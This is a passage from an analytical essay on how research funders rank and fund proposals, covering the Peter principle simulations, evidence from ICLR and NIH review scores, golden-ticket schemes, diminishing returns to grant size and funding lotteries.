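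All of this depends on errors being independent of value, which Kwa and Thomas doubt because they expect ambitious plans to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate. Without independence, choosing by score can do worse than a lottery even if scores are right on average for every candidate. Suppose half the pool is solid projects worth 3, which reviewers always score at 3. The other half is fashionable projects worth 1, which reviewers score at 10 a tenth of the time and at 0 otherwise, so their scores also average 1. A funder with money for 5 percent of the pool funds the projects scored 10 and gets a value of 1 per grant. A lottery would average 2, and a funder who knew about the fashion effect would fund projects scored 3 and get 3.

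We have little evidence on how large real ranking errors are. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs that score text during AI training. Apart from one ambiguous result, the scores looked like a bell curve, which suggests that the errors are thin-tailed. The errors of human grant reviewers may be distributed quite differently.

### Scores that predict the wrong way

Promotion is the clearest case of a backward score. The psychologist Laurence J. Peter argued in 1969 that employers promote people for being good at their current job, so people rise until they reach one they do badly. Pluchino and colleagues simulated a firm with 160 positions on six levels. Workers' competence ranges from 1 to 10, and new workers average 7. The firm dismisses anyone below 4, retires people at 60, and fills each vacancy from the level below. Its efficiency is the total competence of its staff,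 with higher levels counting for more.

They tried two assumptions about promotion. In one, workers keep their competence, give or take a point. In the other, which they call the Peter hypothesis, each promoted worker gets a new random competence unrelated to the old one. The table shows the change in efficiency from the starting level.

| Whom the firm promotes | Competence carries over | New competence at random |
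|---|---|---|
| The best | +9% | −10% |
| The worst | −5% | +12% |
| Anyone, at random | +2% | +1% |
| The best 47% of the time, otherwise the worst | +1.5% | +1.5% |

Max Daniel replies that under the Peter hypothesis, promoting a worker is like re-rolling one die in a set whose sum is the firm's performance. A fair die averages 3.5, so on average re-rolling a six loses 2.5 points, re-rolling a one gains 2.5, and re-rolling a randomly chosen die changes nothing. Random promotion beats promoting the best because, under this hypothesis, promoting the best is the worst possible rule. The follow-up study, *Efficient Promotion Strategies in Hierarchical Organizations* (2011), reported that making even half of promotions random gives a good advantage over naive promotion by merit. Daniel points out that its comparison no longer included the rule of promoting the worst.

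Pluchino and colleagues recommend random promotion, or the mixture of best and worst, to firms that don't know which assumption holds. Their own figures don't support this for a firm that wants the highest average gain. If r is the probability that the Peter hypothesis is true, promoting the best gains 9 − 19r percent on average, promoting the worst gains −5 + 17r, and promoting at random gains 2 − r. Promoting the best therefore has the highest average when r is below 7/18, or about 39 percent, and promoting the worst does when r is above it. At exactly 7/18 all three rules tie at 1.6, just ahead of the mixture. Random promotion never has the highest average except in that tie, but it avoids the losses the other two rules cause when their assumption is wrong, which matters to a firm that won't put any number on r.

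Both assumptions are extreme, and Daniel complains that the simulations skip the plausible middle, where jobs overlap and general ability carries over in part. A rough calculation covers it. Suppose a worker is d points better than average, a fraction c of that advantage survives promotion, and the higher job counts R times as much as the lower one. Promotion adds c × d × R to the firm's weighted total and takes d away from the lower job, where an average newcomer steps in. The part of the gain that depends on the worker is

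d × (c × R − 1).

Promoting the best workers is right if c is greater than 1/R, and promoting the worst is right if c is smaller. For promoting the best to be right, more than half their advantage has to carry over if the higher job counts twice as much, and more than 80 percent if it counts 1.25 times as much. A firm that ignores what the old job loses can therefore choose wrongly even when its best workers would also be the best in the new job. A lottery does as well as the better rule only when c equals 1/R, because every worker is then an equally good choice. The calculation leaves out later promotions and dismissals.

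The more useful fix is to score people for the job they would move into. In a later paper also called *The Peter Principle Revisited*, Rajguru, Churchill and Graham (2025) simulate 100,000 workers, each with four skills: technical, management, compliance and soft skills. Each of the firm's five levels weights these skills differently. In the version where demands change sharply from level to level, the second level weights technical skills at 50 percent, management at 30, compliance at 0 and soft skills at 20. The third level weights them at 0, 50, 30 and 20 percent.

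With these weights, a second-level worker with skills of 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 performs at 0.61 in the present job, and another with skills of 0.3, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 performs at 0.51. Promotion by merit picks the first worker, who would perform at 0.29 on the third level. Choosing by coin toss gives an average third-level performance of about 0.50. Scoring both with the third level's weights picks the second worker, who would perform at 0.70.

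In simulations by Rajguru and colleagues, promotion by merit causes the largest drops in performance when demands change sharply between levels, but it keeps a clear lead when skills transfer. Random promotion typically levels off at an efficiency of about 0.5 in both cases. They also tested two repairs that leave the merit score unchanged and deal with its mistakes after promotion. One demotes workers whose performance falls by 5 percent or more, and the other trains people in their new roles. Both beat plain merit promotion when demands change sharply.

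Real firms make this mistake too. Benson and co-authors, cited by Rajguru and colleagues, analyzed data from more than 200 firms and found that they relied heavily on sales figures when choosing sales managers. Star sellers tended to make weaker managers, judged by their subordinates' later performance, than colleagues the firms had chosen for managerial potential.

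## How well rankings predict impact in practice

A funder could test a ranking by scoring every candidate, funding a random sample from the whole list and measuring how well the scores predicted the results. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) described this test for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and noted that nobody had run it. Funders rarely support proposals they consider weak, so they don't learn what those proposals would have achieved. Academic conferences partly avoid this problem because rejected papers already exist, and their authors often post them online or publish them elsewhere, where other researchers can cite them.

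### Rejected papers at a machine-learning conference

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, publishes reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) uses ICLR records from 2017 to 2024, except 2020, when reviewers could give only four different scores. Of 21,857 submissions, 10,625 were rejections with at least two scores.

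Wang asked which of these papers a selector with a few extra places should have picked. The extra places ranged from 1 to 10 percent of each year's accepted papers, or about 70 to 686 papers in total. Each rule ranked a year's rejected papers and took those at the top. The outcome was a paper's citation percentile among that year's submissions, based on citations over two years. The table shows each rule's advantage, in percentile points, over a uniform lottery among the same rejected papers.

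| How the rule ranks rejected papers | 1% budget | 2% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the panel | 10.69 | 8.27 | 6.99 | 6.63 |
| Highest single score | 9.23 | 8.20 | 6.11 | 5.61 |
| Disagreement among reviewers (variance) | 0.71 | 1.74 | 0.58 | 1.91 |
| Unusual support from one reviewer | 3.77 | 1.48 | −2.51 | −1.12 |

Ranking by the panel's average beat the lottery at every budget. At the 10 percent budget, the gain was 6.63 citation percentile points (95 percent interval 4.11 to 8.66). This is modest, at about a quarter of the standard deviation among rejected papers. With a three-year citation window, which covers papers up to 2022, the gain rises to 11.08 points.

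The estimated gain grows as the budget shrinks, though the interval at 1 percent is so wide (2.73 to 15.98) that the growth could be due to chance. If reviewers made heavy-tailed errors, the gain should eventually fall as the budget shrank. No such fall appears here, perhaps because a scale with a top score limits how wrong a reviewer can be.

Two features of the test favour ranking more than a typical grant competition would. The lottery drew from all the rejected papers, including ones that every reviewer disliked, whereas funders usually hold a draw only among proposals that have passed review. ICLR's reviewers also judged finished papers, which should be easier than judging proposed work.

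### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish private foundation, has given one to each reviewer in one of its programmes since 2017. The US National Science Foundation described a similar scheme in 2023, and its 2027 budget request proposes trials. Supporters argue that averaging scores favours proposals nobody objects to over those that one expert loves and the others doubt. They also worry that panels avoid risk. In a 2025 working paper by Azoulay and Greenblatt, covered in Wang's literature review, NIH panels appear to penalise researchers who change direction when they apply to renew a grant.

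Reviewers would have many chances to use such a vote. In one set of votes from the Swiss National Science Foundation, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line.

Wang measured lone support by the gap between a paper's highest and second-highest scores, adjusted for the panel's average and the number of reviewers. Scores of 8, 4 and 3 have the same average as scores of 5, 5 and 5, but their gap is 4 rather than 0. Picking the papers with the largest adjusted gaps worked about as well as a lottery. At the 10 percent budget, the picks averaged 1.12 points below the lottery, with a 90 percent interval from −3.30 to 0.63. Wang treats two rules as equivalent when that interval stays within 5 points of zero. The result at the 10 percent budget meets this test, but the result at the 5 percent budget doesn't, because its interval reached −5.47. Wang chose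 the 5-point margin after looking at preliminary results, and neither result would pass with a 3-point margin.

The comparison with the panel's average is clearer. At the 10 percent budget, ranking by the average beat ranking by lone support by 7.75 points (interval 4.35 to 11.09).

Papers with a high single score did receive more citations, but mainly because they tend to have high averages too. Once Wang adjusted the highest score for the panel's average, its advantage over the lottery vanished. Wang also paired rejected papers that had at least one score above the year's estimated acceptance bar with rejected papers that had none, matching them on year, average score and number of reviewers. In the 698 pairs with citation records for both papers, those with a score above the bar were ahead by only 0.17 points, with an interval from −2.60 to 2.76. The simplest explanation is that a lone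 high score is mostly error, which averaging reduces.

Real golden tickets might still work better than the ICLR result suggests, because ICLR's reviewers had no tickets to spend. A reviewer with only one would probably save it for a proposal they felt strongly about, and might know something that the scores don't capture. The only published study of Villum's programme consists of interviews and surveys about how grantees see risk.

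Better evidence comes from ARPA-E, a US agency for energy technology whose programme directors choose projects themselves. According to Wang's review, Goldstein and Kearney found in 2024 that these directors favour proposals that reviewers disagree about, with no significant loss in short-term performance. They didn't test whether choosing the same number of projects by average score would have done better.

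### Papers with no citation record

Wang found no usable citation record for 30 percent of the rejected papers, and the figures above leave them out. Nearly all the gaps are recent, with coverage of 97 percent for 2021 but 61 percent for 2022, 55 percent for 2023 and 56 percent for 2024. Papers without a record may still have been cited, since their authors may have changed the title or published them where the databases couldn't match them. Wang searched again for a sample of 150 papers with no known publication and found 8 of them, uncertain candidates for 107 and nothing for the other 35.

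To test how much the missing papers matter, Wang gave them the lowest percentile, the average percentile of the known papers, or the percentile of a paper with no citations. Under these assumptions, at the 10 percent budget, the gain from ranking by panel average ranged from 5.05 to 9.88 points, and the result for lone support ranged from −1.52 to −0.69. Without any assumption about the missing papers, lone support could be from 31 points worse than the lottery to 30 points better.

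The missing papers would have to be very unusual to produce such extreme values. The lone-support rule picked 231 papers with no record. If these did as well as the average known rejection, the rule would fall 0.69 points short of the lottery. For the rule to beat the lottery by 5 points, they would have to do about 18 points better than the average known rejection. The panel average also leads lone support by more, 11 points, in the years up to 2022, where 86 percent of rejected papers have records.

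### Grant scores and later citations

Tests on grants are older, and their results look contradictory. The NIH converts an application's average score from a review committee into a percentile, the share of the committee's applications that scored at least as well, so a lower percentile is better. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) cites two early tests, one with over 400 renewals at one NIH institute and one with 1,492 grants at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Neither found a correlation between percentiles and later publications.

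*Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015) followed 6,873 NHLBI grants made between 1980 and 2011. They led to 62,468 articles, 22 percent of which were among the most-cited tenth for their topic, type and year. Better-ranked grants produced modestly more of these top articles. But the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a better score than a randomly chosen failure, was only 0.52. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Better-ranked grants also had larger budgets, and there was no link between rank and the number of top articles per million dollars spent.

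A much larger analysis, covering 137,215 NIH grants, did find that better-ranked grants were cited more. Among grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year, those ranked ten percentile points worse received about 20 percent fewer citations. Adjusting for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions reduced the difference to about 15 percent.

Fang and colleagues reanalyzed the 102,740 grants in this dataset with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH institutes now seldom fund anything worse. The percentile explained only about 1 percent of the variance in citations among these grants, and the area under the curve was 0.54 for separating grants above the median from those below it. Only grants at the 2nd percentile or better did significantly better than all those ranked below them. Even among grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17 percent drew no citations.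 Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could identify the top 20 percent and the NIH could then choose among these at random or by its own priorities.

A ranking that explains only one percent of the variance in outcomes can still matter when outcomes are heavy-tailed. Suppose half of all proposals have a 2 percent chance of a breakthrough, the other half have a 1 percent chance, and reviewers know exactly which are which. Their ranking explains less than 0.2 percent of the variance in outcomes, because outcomes depend mostly on luck. Yet funding the better half produces an average of 2 breakthroughs per hundred grants, a third more than the 1.5 from a lottery.

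The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the citations lost under the lottery that Fang and colleagues proposed. Suppose the NIH can afford half of the proposals in the top 20 percentiles. Funding the better half improves the average percentile by about 5 points compared with drawing lots. In their data, each point corresponds to 9.6 more citations, so ranking gains about 48 citations per grant, compared with a median of 128. Part of this gain may come from timing, because recent grants tend to have both better percentiles and more citations. The estimated gain is about 11 percent when based on grants reviewed by the same committee in the same year. These estimates don't include whatever the lottery saves in reviewing.

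### Why outcomes of funded work understate prediction

All these grant comparisons include only funded applications. In 2007 and 2008 the NIH funded 17.4 percent of the 39,337 new applications that Lindner and Nakamura examined, and 97 percent of the funded ones had a percentile of 30 or better. Limiting a sample to a narrow band of scores, which statisticians call range restriction, shrinks the correlation between score and outcome because the differences in score become small compared with everything else that affects the outcome.

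Lindner and Nakamura give the example of a screening test for pilots. Among all trainees, scores had a correlation of 0.64 with completing the training. Among the 13 percent with the highest scores, the correlation was only 0.18.

A standard formula estimates the size of the effect. It assumes that outcomes rise in a straight line with scores and scatter equally at every level:

r_funded = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

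Here r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of scores among funded applicants divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If scores follow a bell curve and the funder takes the top 13 percent, u is about 0.43. The formula then reduces the pilots' correlation of 0.64 to 0.34, which accounts for most of the drop.

For a funder that takes the top 20 percent, u, the ratio of the standard deviation of scores among funded proposals to that among all applicants, is about 0.47. The correlation of about 0.09 between percentiles and citations in Fang and colleagues' sample would then correspond to about 0.19 among all applicants, and scores would explain about 3.5 percent of the variance in citations rather than under 1 percent. This is still weak. However, the calculation extrapolates to proposals that nobody funded, and a committee that is good at identifying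 hopeless proposals would do better than the formula implies.

A funder deciding whether to review proposals at all needs to know the correlation between rankings and impact across all applicants. If reviewers have already picked out the good proposals, the choice between ranking them and drawing lots depends on the correlation within that narrower group.

The NIH's funding decisions also make review scores look less informative than they were. Its institutes chose about 15 percent of the grants in Lindner and Nakamura's data out of order, passing over proposals with better scores. Staff picked the poorly scored proposals that they thought stood out, then negotiated changes to fix the problems reviewers had raised, so these projects should do better than their original scores suggest. The analysis of 137,215 grants shows a trace of this effect in the roughly 1 percent of grants with percentiles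 worse than 50, where worse scores went with more citations.

Range restriction may also explain why smaller studies disagree. The American Institute of Biological Sciences reviewed 2,063 applications to one programme, which funded 227 of them. In *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) found a moderate correlation between the scores of those 227 and their later citations. *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders* covers the first 117 research groups in a Hungarian programme and reports correlations ranging from −0.12 to 0.09, none significant.

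The problem is worse for any study of reviewer disagreement. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* used the same 227 funded projects and found no link between disagreement and citations. But a proposal that one reviewer loved and the others disliked rarely wins funding, so the sample would contain few of the proposals that golden tickets are meant for.

### Grants from below the funding line

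In 2009 the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act gave the NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years. Part of the money went to proposals that had narrowly missed funding. NHLBI planned to extend funding from the 15th percentile to the 25th, and to the 35th for early-stage researchers. This slightly widened the range of scores for which outcomes are known.

*Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared 165 NHLBI grants funded only because of the stimulus with 458 that had met the normal payline. The median citation impact per million dollars, adjusted for subject and year, was 2.15 for the stimulus grants and 2.03 for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The stimulus grants were smaller (a median of $1.03 million against $1.87 million) and shorter (3.0 years against 4.9). If the first million dollars of a grant produces more citation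 impact than the second, comparing impact per dollar favours the stimulus grants.

A median is also a poor measure of a programme whose value comes from a few exceptional grants. The sample was small for such variable outcomes, and judging from the spread of the results, chance alone could easily shift the ratio of the two medians by around 15 percent.

*Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) used the same stimulus across the whole NIH, where it rescued about 4,500 projects. The rescued projects had 13.8 percent less citation impact per dollar than regular ones. They were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce an article in the top 5 percent by citations, but no more likely to produce nothing. The gap nearly disappeared once the study accounted for the size of the team, its recent grant money and the institution's record of winning grants. This suggests that the NIH's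 selection relied largely on information a funder could find on an application form, and that it was helped by the tendency of productive researchers to stay productive.

Danthi and colleagues couldn't have reliably detected a gap of 14 percent, so the two results are compatible. Proposals just below the funding line are probably somewhat worse on average than those above it, but that difference is much smaller than the variation among individual projects.

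A large gap in impact between proposals just above and just below the funding line would be surprising, because the same proposal can fall on either side depending on who sits on the panel. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, estimated how often this happens using 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, 620 of which won funding. Panels of 7 to 13 members had scored the proposals. They repeatedly redrew each proposal's scores at random from those its panel had given, so that some members counted more than once and others not at all, and ranked the proposals again each time.

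| Result across the redrawn panels | Proposals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always funded | 255 | 9% |
| Sometimes funded | 788 | 29% |
| Never funded | 1,662 | 61% |

Of the 620 winning proposals, 59 percent would have lost under at least one redrawn panel. This doesn't mean that a winner had a 59 percent chance of losing. The redrawn panels reused the scores of the original members, who had heard the same discussion, so Graves and colleagues expected two truly separate panels to disagree more. Their method measures whether panels agree and can't show whether they are right.

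### The best outcomes

Much of the evidence fits the common claim that reviewers are better at separating weak proposals from strong ones than strong ones from exceptional ones. Fang and colleagues report general agreement that panels can spot serious flaws, ranking by average score did well among ICLR's rejected papers, and the NIH's percentiles are poor predictors of which good proposals will do best. No dataset here clearly shows that a panel's top choices were worse than a random pick.

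The analysis of 137,215 NIH grants is an important exception to the pattern. Grants scored ten percentile points worse had about 22 percent fewer papers among the 0.1 percent most cited, and 15 percent fewer citations overall. The association was strongest among the best-scored proposals, and scores did little to screen out projects that led to rarely cited papers. By this measure, committees were better at recognising exceptional proposals than at screening out poor ones. But the analysis covered only funded grants, most of which had already passed that screening, and citations are an imperfect measure of impact. Lindner and Nakamura point out that even papers with over 1,000 citations often turn out to be wrong.

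ICLR's data can't settle how well rankings predict impact, because an average percentile barely reflects extreme successes. Suppose a paper's value follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.5. One rule picks 100 papers at the 60th percentile, each worth 1.84, for a total of 184. Another picks 99 papers at the median, each worth 1.59, and one at the 99.99th percentile, worth 464. The second rule's picks average 9.5 percentile points lower but are worth 621 in total, more than three times as much.

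Measuring value directly instead of by percentile wouldn't solve the problem, because there are too few extreme successes to compare. At Wang's largest budget, each rule picks 686 papers. A lottery would pick on average 0.7 papers from the top 0.1 percent of the rejected pool, and a golden ticket that doubled the odds would pick 1.4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

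## Why maximising impact concentrates funding

So far we have assumed that every winner receives one grant of a fixed size. Many funders also decide how much each winner gets, and maximising total impact can then concentrate the money on very few people.

Take the candidates A, B and C again, and let 5, 3 and 1 now be the expected impact of each million spent on them. If every further million does as much good as the first,

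total payoff = v_1 × b_1 + v_2 × b_2 + … + v_n × b_n,

where b_i is the money candidate i receives and v_i is the expected impact per unit of money. A funder with three million gets 9 by dividing it equally and 15 by giving it all to A. Moving a million from B to A gains 2 however much A already has, so the funder never reaches a point where it pays to stop.

When payoff is proportional to money, concentrating funding is always best, even without heavy tails. If the three candidates are worth 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00 per million, giving everything to the top one beats an even split by only 1 percent. If they are worth 100, 10 and 1, doing so yields 2.7 times as much as an even split. The spread between candidates determines how much the funder gains by concentrating.

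### A test on 4,400 researchers

Sorzano and Pueche-Granados tested allocation rules on real careers. They took the records of about 4,400 researchers at 20 institutions from OpenAlex, a public database of publications, and split them into two consecutive five-year periods. For each period they recorded each researcher's number of papers, average citations per paper and citations to the most-cited paper. They converted each figure to a percentile rank within the researcher's institution, from 0 to 1, and averaged the three. The first-period average is the score, s_i, and the second-period average is the outcome.

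Their deterministic rule gives researcher i this share of the budget:

share_i = α × [λ/N + (1 − λ) × s_i/Σs] + (1 − α) × s_i^γ/Σs^γ.

N is the number of researchers, and Σ means a sum over all of them. The exploration share, α, is the part of the budget that the rule spreads widely. The uniformity parameter, λ, sets the balance between dividing that part equally and dividing it in proportion to scores. The concentration parameter, γ, controls how strongly the rest of the budget favours the top scorers, with higher values giving them more. For four researchers with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, setting α to 0.2, λ to 0.5 and γ to 2 gives the top scorer 46 percent of the budget and the lowest scorer 8 percent. With α at 0 and γ at 10, the top scorer gets 92 percent.

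Sorzano and Pueche-Granados searched for the settings that gave the highest sum of budget share times second-period outcome. The best settings had no exploration, and the sum kept rising with γ up to the largest value they tried. They then tested a lottery weighted towards high scorers, which they derive from a penalty on uneven chances. The best version of this lottery also had no exploration and funded 5 of the 4,400 researchers. They attribute the concentration to outcomes being heavy-tailed and partly predictable.

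The data can't support the claim about heavy tails, because using percentile ranks removed the tails. A researcher at the top of the scale counts for twice as much as one in the middle, even with a thousand times the citations. Dividing the money equally among everyone scores about 0.5 on this measure, and no division can score more than 1. The rule still concentrated funding because the objective is linear in money and researchers with better first-period scores tended to do better later.

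The objective also assumes that money doesn't change performance. The second-period outcomes are what researchers achieved with the funding they had. A rule that gives one person the entire budget is scored on that person's existing record, with no penalty for leaving the other 4,399 people without money to work with. The test therefore measures how well a rule identifies future high performers, not what they would do with more money.

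### Diminishing returns

A researcher has limited hours and usually runs the most promising experiments first, so extra funding tends to produce less and less. In a simple model, candidate i produces v_i × b_i^β with funding b_i, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a candidate needs four times the money to produce twice as much.

An extra unit of money then produces β × v_i × b_i^(β − 1), which falls as b_i grows. If it would produce more with A than with B, the funder should move money from B to A until the two are equal. At the best division, v_i × b_i^(β − 1) therefore has the same value for every candidate, and solving for b_i gives

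b_i proportional to v_i^(1/(1 − β)).

This is the concentrating part of Sorzano and Pueche-Granados's rule, with γ equal to 1/(1 − β). A funder should therefore choose γ based on how quickly returns diminish, so γ should be 2 when β is 0.5. The table applies the formula to candidates worth 5, 3 and 1. The last column shows the effective number of recipients, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares and equals 3 when all three get the same amount.

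| β | Exponent 1/(1 − β) | A's share | B's share | C's share | Effective number of recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 60% | 32% | 8% | 2.13 |
| 0.33 | 1.49 | 64% | 30% | 6% | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 71% | 26% | 3% | 1.73 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 93% | 7% | 0.03% | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 99.4% | 0.6% | almost 0 | 1.01 |

With β at 0.5 and a budget of 1, the best division produces 5.92, an equal split produces 5.20, and giving everything to A produces 5.00. In this example, a funder who ignores the differences between candidates does better than one who backs only the best. As β approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the best division gives nearly the whole budget to the strongest candidate.

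The formula needs v_i to be the expected impact itself, and a percentile rank is a poor substitute. If expected impacts follow a Pareto law with a tail index of 1.5, the researcher at the 99th percentile has an expected impact about 21.5 times the minimum, and the median researcher about 1.6 times. With an exponent of 2, the researcher at the 99th percentile then gets 184 times as much money as the median researcher. If v_i is instead the percentile rank, 0.99 for one and 0.5 for the other, the same exponent gives the higher-ranked researcher only about 4 times as much.

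Once returns diminish, heavy tails matter for the best allocation only if they are in expected impact. In the earlier example where luck supplied nearly all the skew, quality ran from 1.00 to 1.07, so with β at 0.5 the best candidate should get only 14 percent more money than the worst. If expected impacts follow a Pareto law with tail index a, the impact-maximising budgets follow a Pareto law with tail index a × (1 − β). If a is 3 and β is 0.5, the top 1 percent of a large pool account for 4.6 percent of the total expected impact per unit but should receive 21.5 percent of the money.

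The formula can also be used to check an existing allocation. The expression v_i × b_i^(β − 1) is output per unit of money, and it is equal for everyone when the allocation maximises total output. If small grants produce more per dollar than large ones, money is too concentrated, and if they produce less, it is too spread out. The check assumes that β is the same for everyone and that grants have no minimum size.

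Sorzano and Pueche-Granados accept that returns diminish beyond a certain point, but argue that people usually justify spreading money by goals other than impact, such as fairness or renewal. The formula shows that even a funder who cares only about impact should spread money, to a degree that depends on β.

### Measured returns to larger grants

Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 92 papers on the subject. Nineteen compared grant size with scientific performance, and 17 of these found that larger grants did worse or no better, or that returns levelled off or diminished above some size. The other two found positive effects of grant size but didn't look for a point where returns begin to fall.

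The funding level at which returns diminish varies widely. Among 2,938 grants from one NIH institute, funding above about $250,000 to $300,000 brought only modest gains, and a laboratory's output fell once its funding passed about $750,000. Among 1,755 grants from another NIH institute, diminishing returns set in above about $4.5 million. A South African study matched holders of well-funded research chairs with equally rated researchers who had none, and each additional publication by the chair holders cost 22 times as much.

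Most of these studies measure output by counting papers or citations. Ten of the 24 studies of funding and performance in the review report simple correlations without adjusting for other differences. Large grants often go to expensive kinds of research, which lowers their output per dollar for reasons unrelated to diminishing returns. The best researchers also tend to win the largest grants, which biases the comparison in the other direction.

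In *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) studied 12,720 researchers in Québec and found that additional funding produced smaller gains as a researcher's total funding rose. Co-author Vincent Larivière gave Canadian MPs a possible explanation in testimony published on openparliament.ca. He said that a professor with more money can't necessarily work more hours, so the money should go to someone else.

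Direct estimates of β exist for some grants. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* reports that a grant 10 percent larger leads to about 4.3 percent more publications and raises their measured quality by about 2.7 percent. Across all of a researcher's funding, 10 percent more money leads to about 3.3 percent more publications, but their measured quality falls by about 1 percent. With a β of 0.33, two equally good researchers who split a budget evenly produce 59 percent more papers than one who gets all of it.

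Breakthroughs may need more concentrated funding than publications do. *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino, 2023) comes closer to measuring novelty than a publication count does. The study covers 182,810 Japanese grants in the life sciences and medicine. It counts how often the recipients' papers used the keywords that were spreading fastest at the time, giving those that later became very common 100 times the weight of the rest. Researchers with larger grants produced more new keywords, but the smallest grants, under 5 million yen a year, produced the most per yen.

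This result probably overstates the advantage of small grants. Ohniwa and colleagues credited each grant with everything its holder published over the next six years, including work that other grants paid for and work the holder would have done anyway. Dividing a laboratory's whole output by the amount of one small grant makes the grant look very productive.

In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) estimate each researcher's productivity from survey answers instead of publication counts. They asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for $250,000 or $1 million of guaranteed research money, or for fewer administrative duties. Someone who would give up a lot presumably expects to do a lot with the money. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for each research dollar. The estimates come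 from a model in which output depends on both money and time, so more money without more time brings diminishing returns.

Within a broad field, researchers at the 90th percentile believed they were about 52 times as productive as those at the 10th, and the top of the productivity distribution followed a power law with an exponent of about 2 to 3. Reallocating each field's budget and duties to maximise output in the model raised output by 160 percent but reduced the standard deviation of budgets by 18 percent. Reallocating only the money accounted for nearly all of the gain. Existing budgets are already about as unequal as the output-maximising ones, but many of the large ones go to the wrong researchers. On average, a researcher's budget was about $70,000 above or below the level that would maximise output, roughly half the average budget.

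Bertolotti and colleagues call their estimates of the gain plausible upper bounds. The estimates rely on researchers' answers to hypothetical questions, so overconfident researchers look more productive than they are. A funder would also struggle to capture the gain, since characteristics such as rank, age and gender explained very little of who had too much or too little money. Researchers with stronger publication and grant records tended to have slightly more than the model recommends, which weakens the case for concentrating money by past publications, as Sorzano and Pueche-Granados's rule does.

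Researchers also disagree about whether funding is more or less concentrated than output. Under the formula, the two should be equally concentrated. Aagaard and colleagues cite Hicks and Katz, who argue that funders dislike inequality and spread money more evenly than differences in publications and citations justify. Aagaard and colleagues also cite a Japanese study by Shibayama, which found that funding was more unequal among researchers than publications were.

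### Splitting the money or drawing lots

Diminishing returns favour dividing the money, though they are often cited in favour of lotteries. Suppose two candidates are equally good and β is 0.5. Giving each half of a budget of 1 produces 2 × √0.5, or 1.41, whereas tossing a coin and giving the winner everything produces 1. The coin toss gives both candidates an equal chance, but one still gets all the money, and the second half of it produces less than it would have with the other candidate.

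A draw becomes useful when small grants achieve nothing. A laboratory may have to hire a technician and buy a microscope before it can produce any results. Let c be this fixed cost, and suppose output is v × (b − c)^β for a grant b larger than c, and zero otherwise. A funder with a budget B and many equally good candidates can make B/b grants, which together produce

(B/b) × v × (b − c)^β.

This is highest when b = c/(1 − β). If β is 0.5, the best grant is twice the fixed cost.

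With a budget of $100 million and a fixed cost of $100,000, the best grant size is $200,000, which is enough for 500 grants. If 400 equally good candidates apply, the funder should give each $250,000. If 1,000 apply, an equal split gives each exactly the fixed cost and produces nothing, so the funder has to leave some out. Choosing 500 by lottery does far better, but no better than any other way of picking 500 equally good candidates. If the candidates differ, ranking them correctly does better than a lottery.

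A minimum grant size is a reason to select among applicants, and a lottery is one way to do it. The minimum is probably high where research needs expensive equipment. Gigerenzer and colleagues point to telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers, which no funder could provide by dividing its money into small equal shares. They also cite evidence that small groups often fail to reach a critical mass. Bertolotti and colleagues find that money matters most relative to time in chemistry and engineering and least in the social sciences, where a small grant may achieve more.

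### Baseline funding against lotteries

Funders can avoid selection altogether by giving every researcher a modest regular sum, known as baseline funding. *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?* (Sakamoto 2023, *Philosophy of Science*) used a simulation to compare baseline funding with a lottery. Shahar Avin's earlier simulations had favoured a mixture of peer review and lottery, but they didn't include baseline funding.

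In Sakamoto's model, each square on a 101 by 101 grid is a research project, and its height is the significance of what a scientist would find there. The significant projects cluster in a few hills. Twenty scientists start at random places and keep moving to the most significant neighbouring square. Each square is worth little after someone has explored it. In each round the funder hands out 50 units of money, and one unit pays for one project on average. Part of the money goes to the five scientists who found the most in the previous round. The rest goes either to five lottery winners or to all 20 scientists equally. Anyone who does no research for two rounds in a row leaves, and a newcomer replaces them. Newcomers from other fields start at a random place, while those trained within the field start where an existing scientist is working.

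The result depends on where newcomers come from. When they all came from outside the field, the lottery and baseline funding did about equally well, and the best results came from giving 60 to 80 percent of the money to past performers. When they all came from within the field, baseline funding did clearly better except in the very short run, and moving any funding from competition to the lottery made the field less productive. Baseline funding had a clear advantage when fewer than about 20 percent of newcomers came from outside, and the lottery did slightly better above that level.

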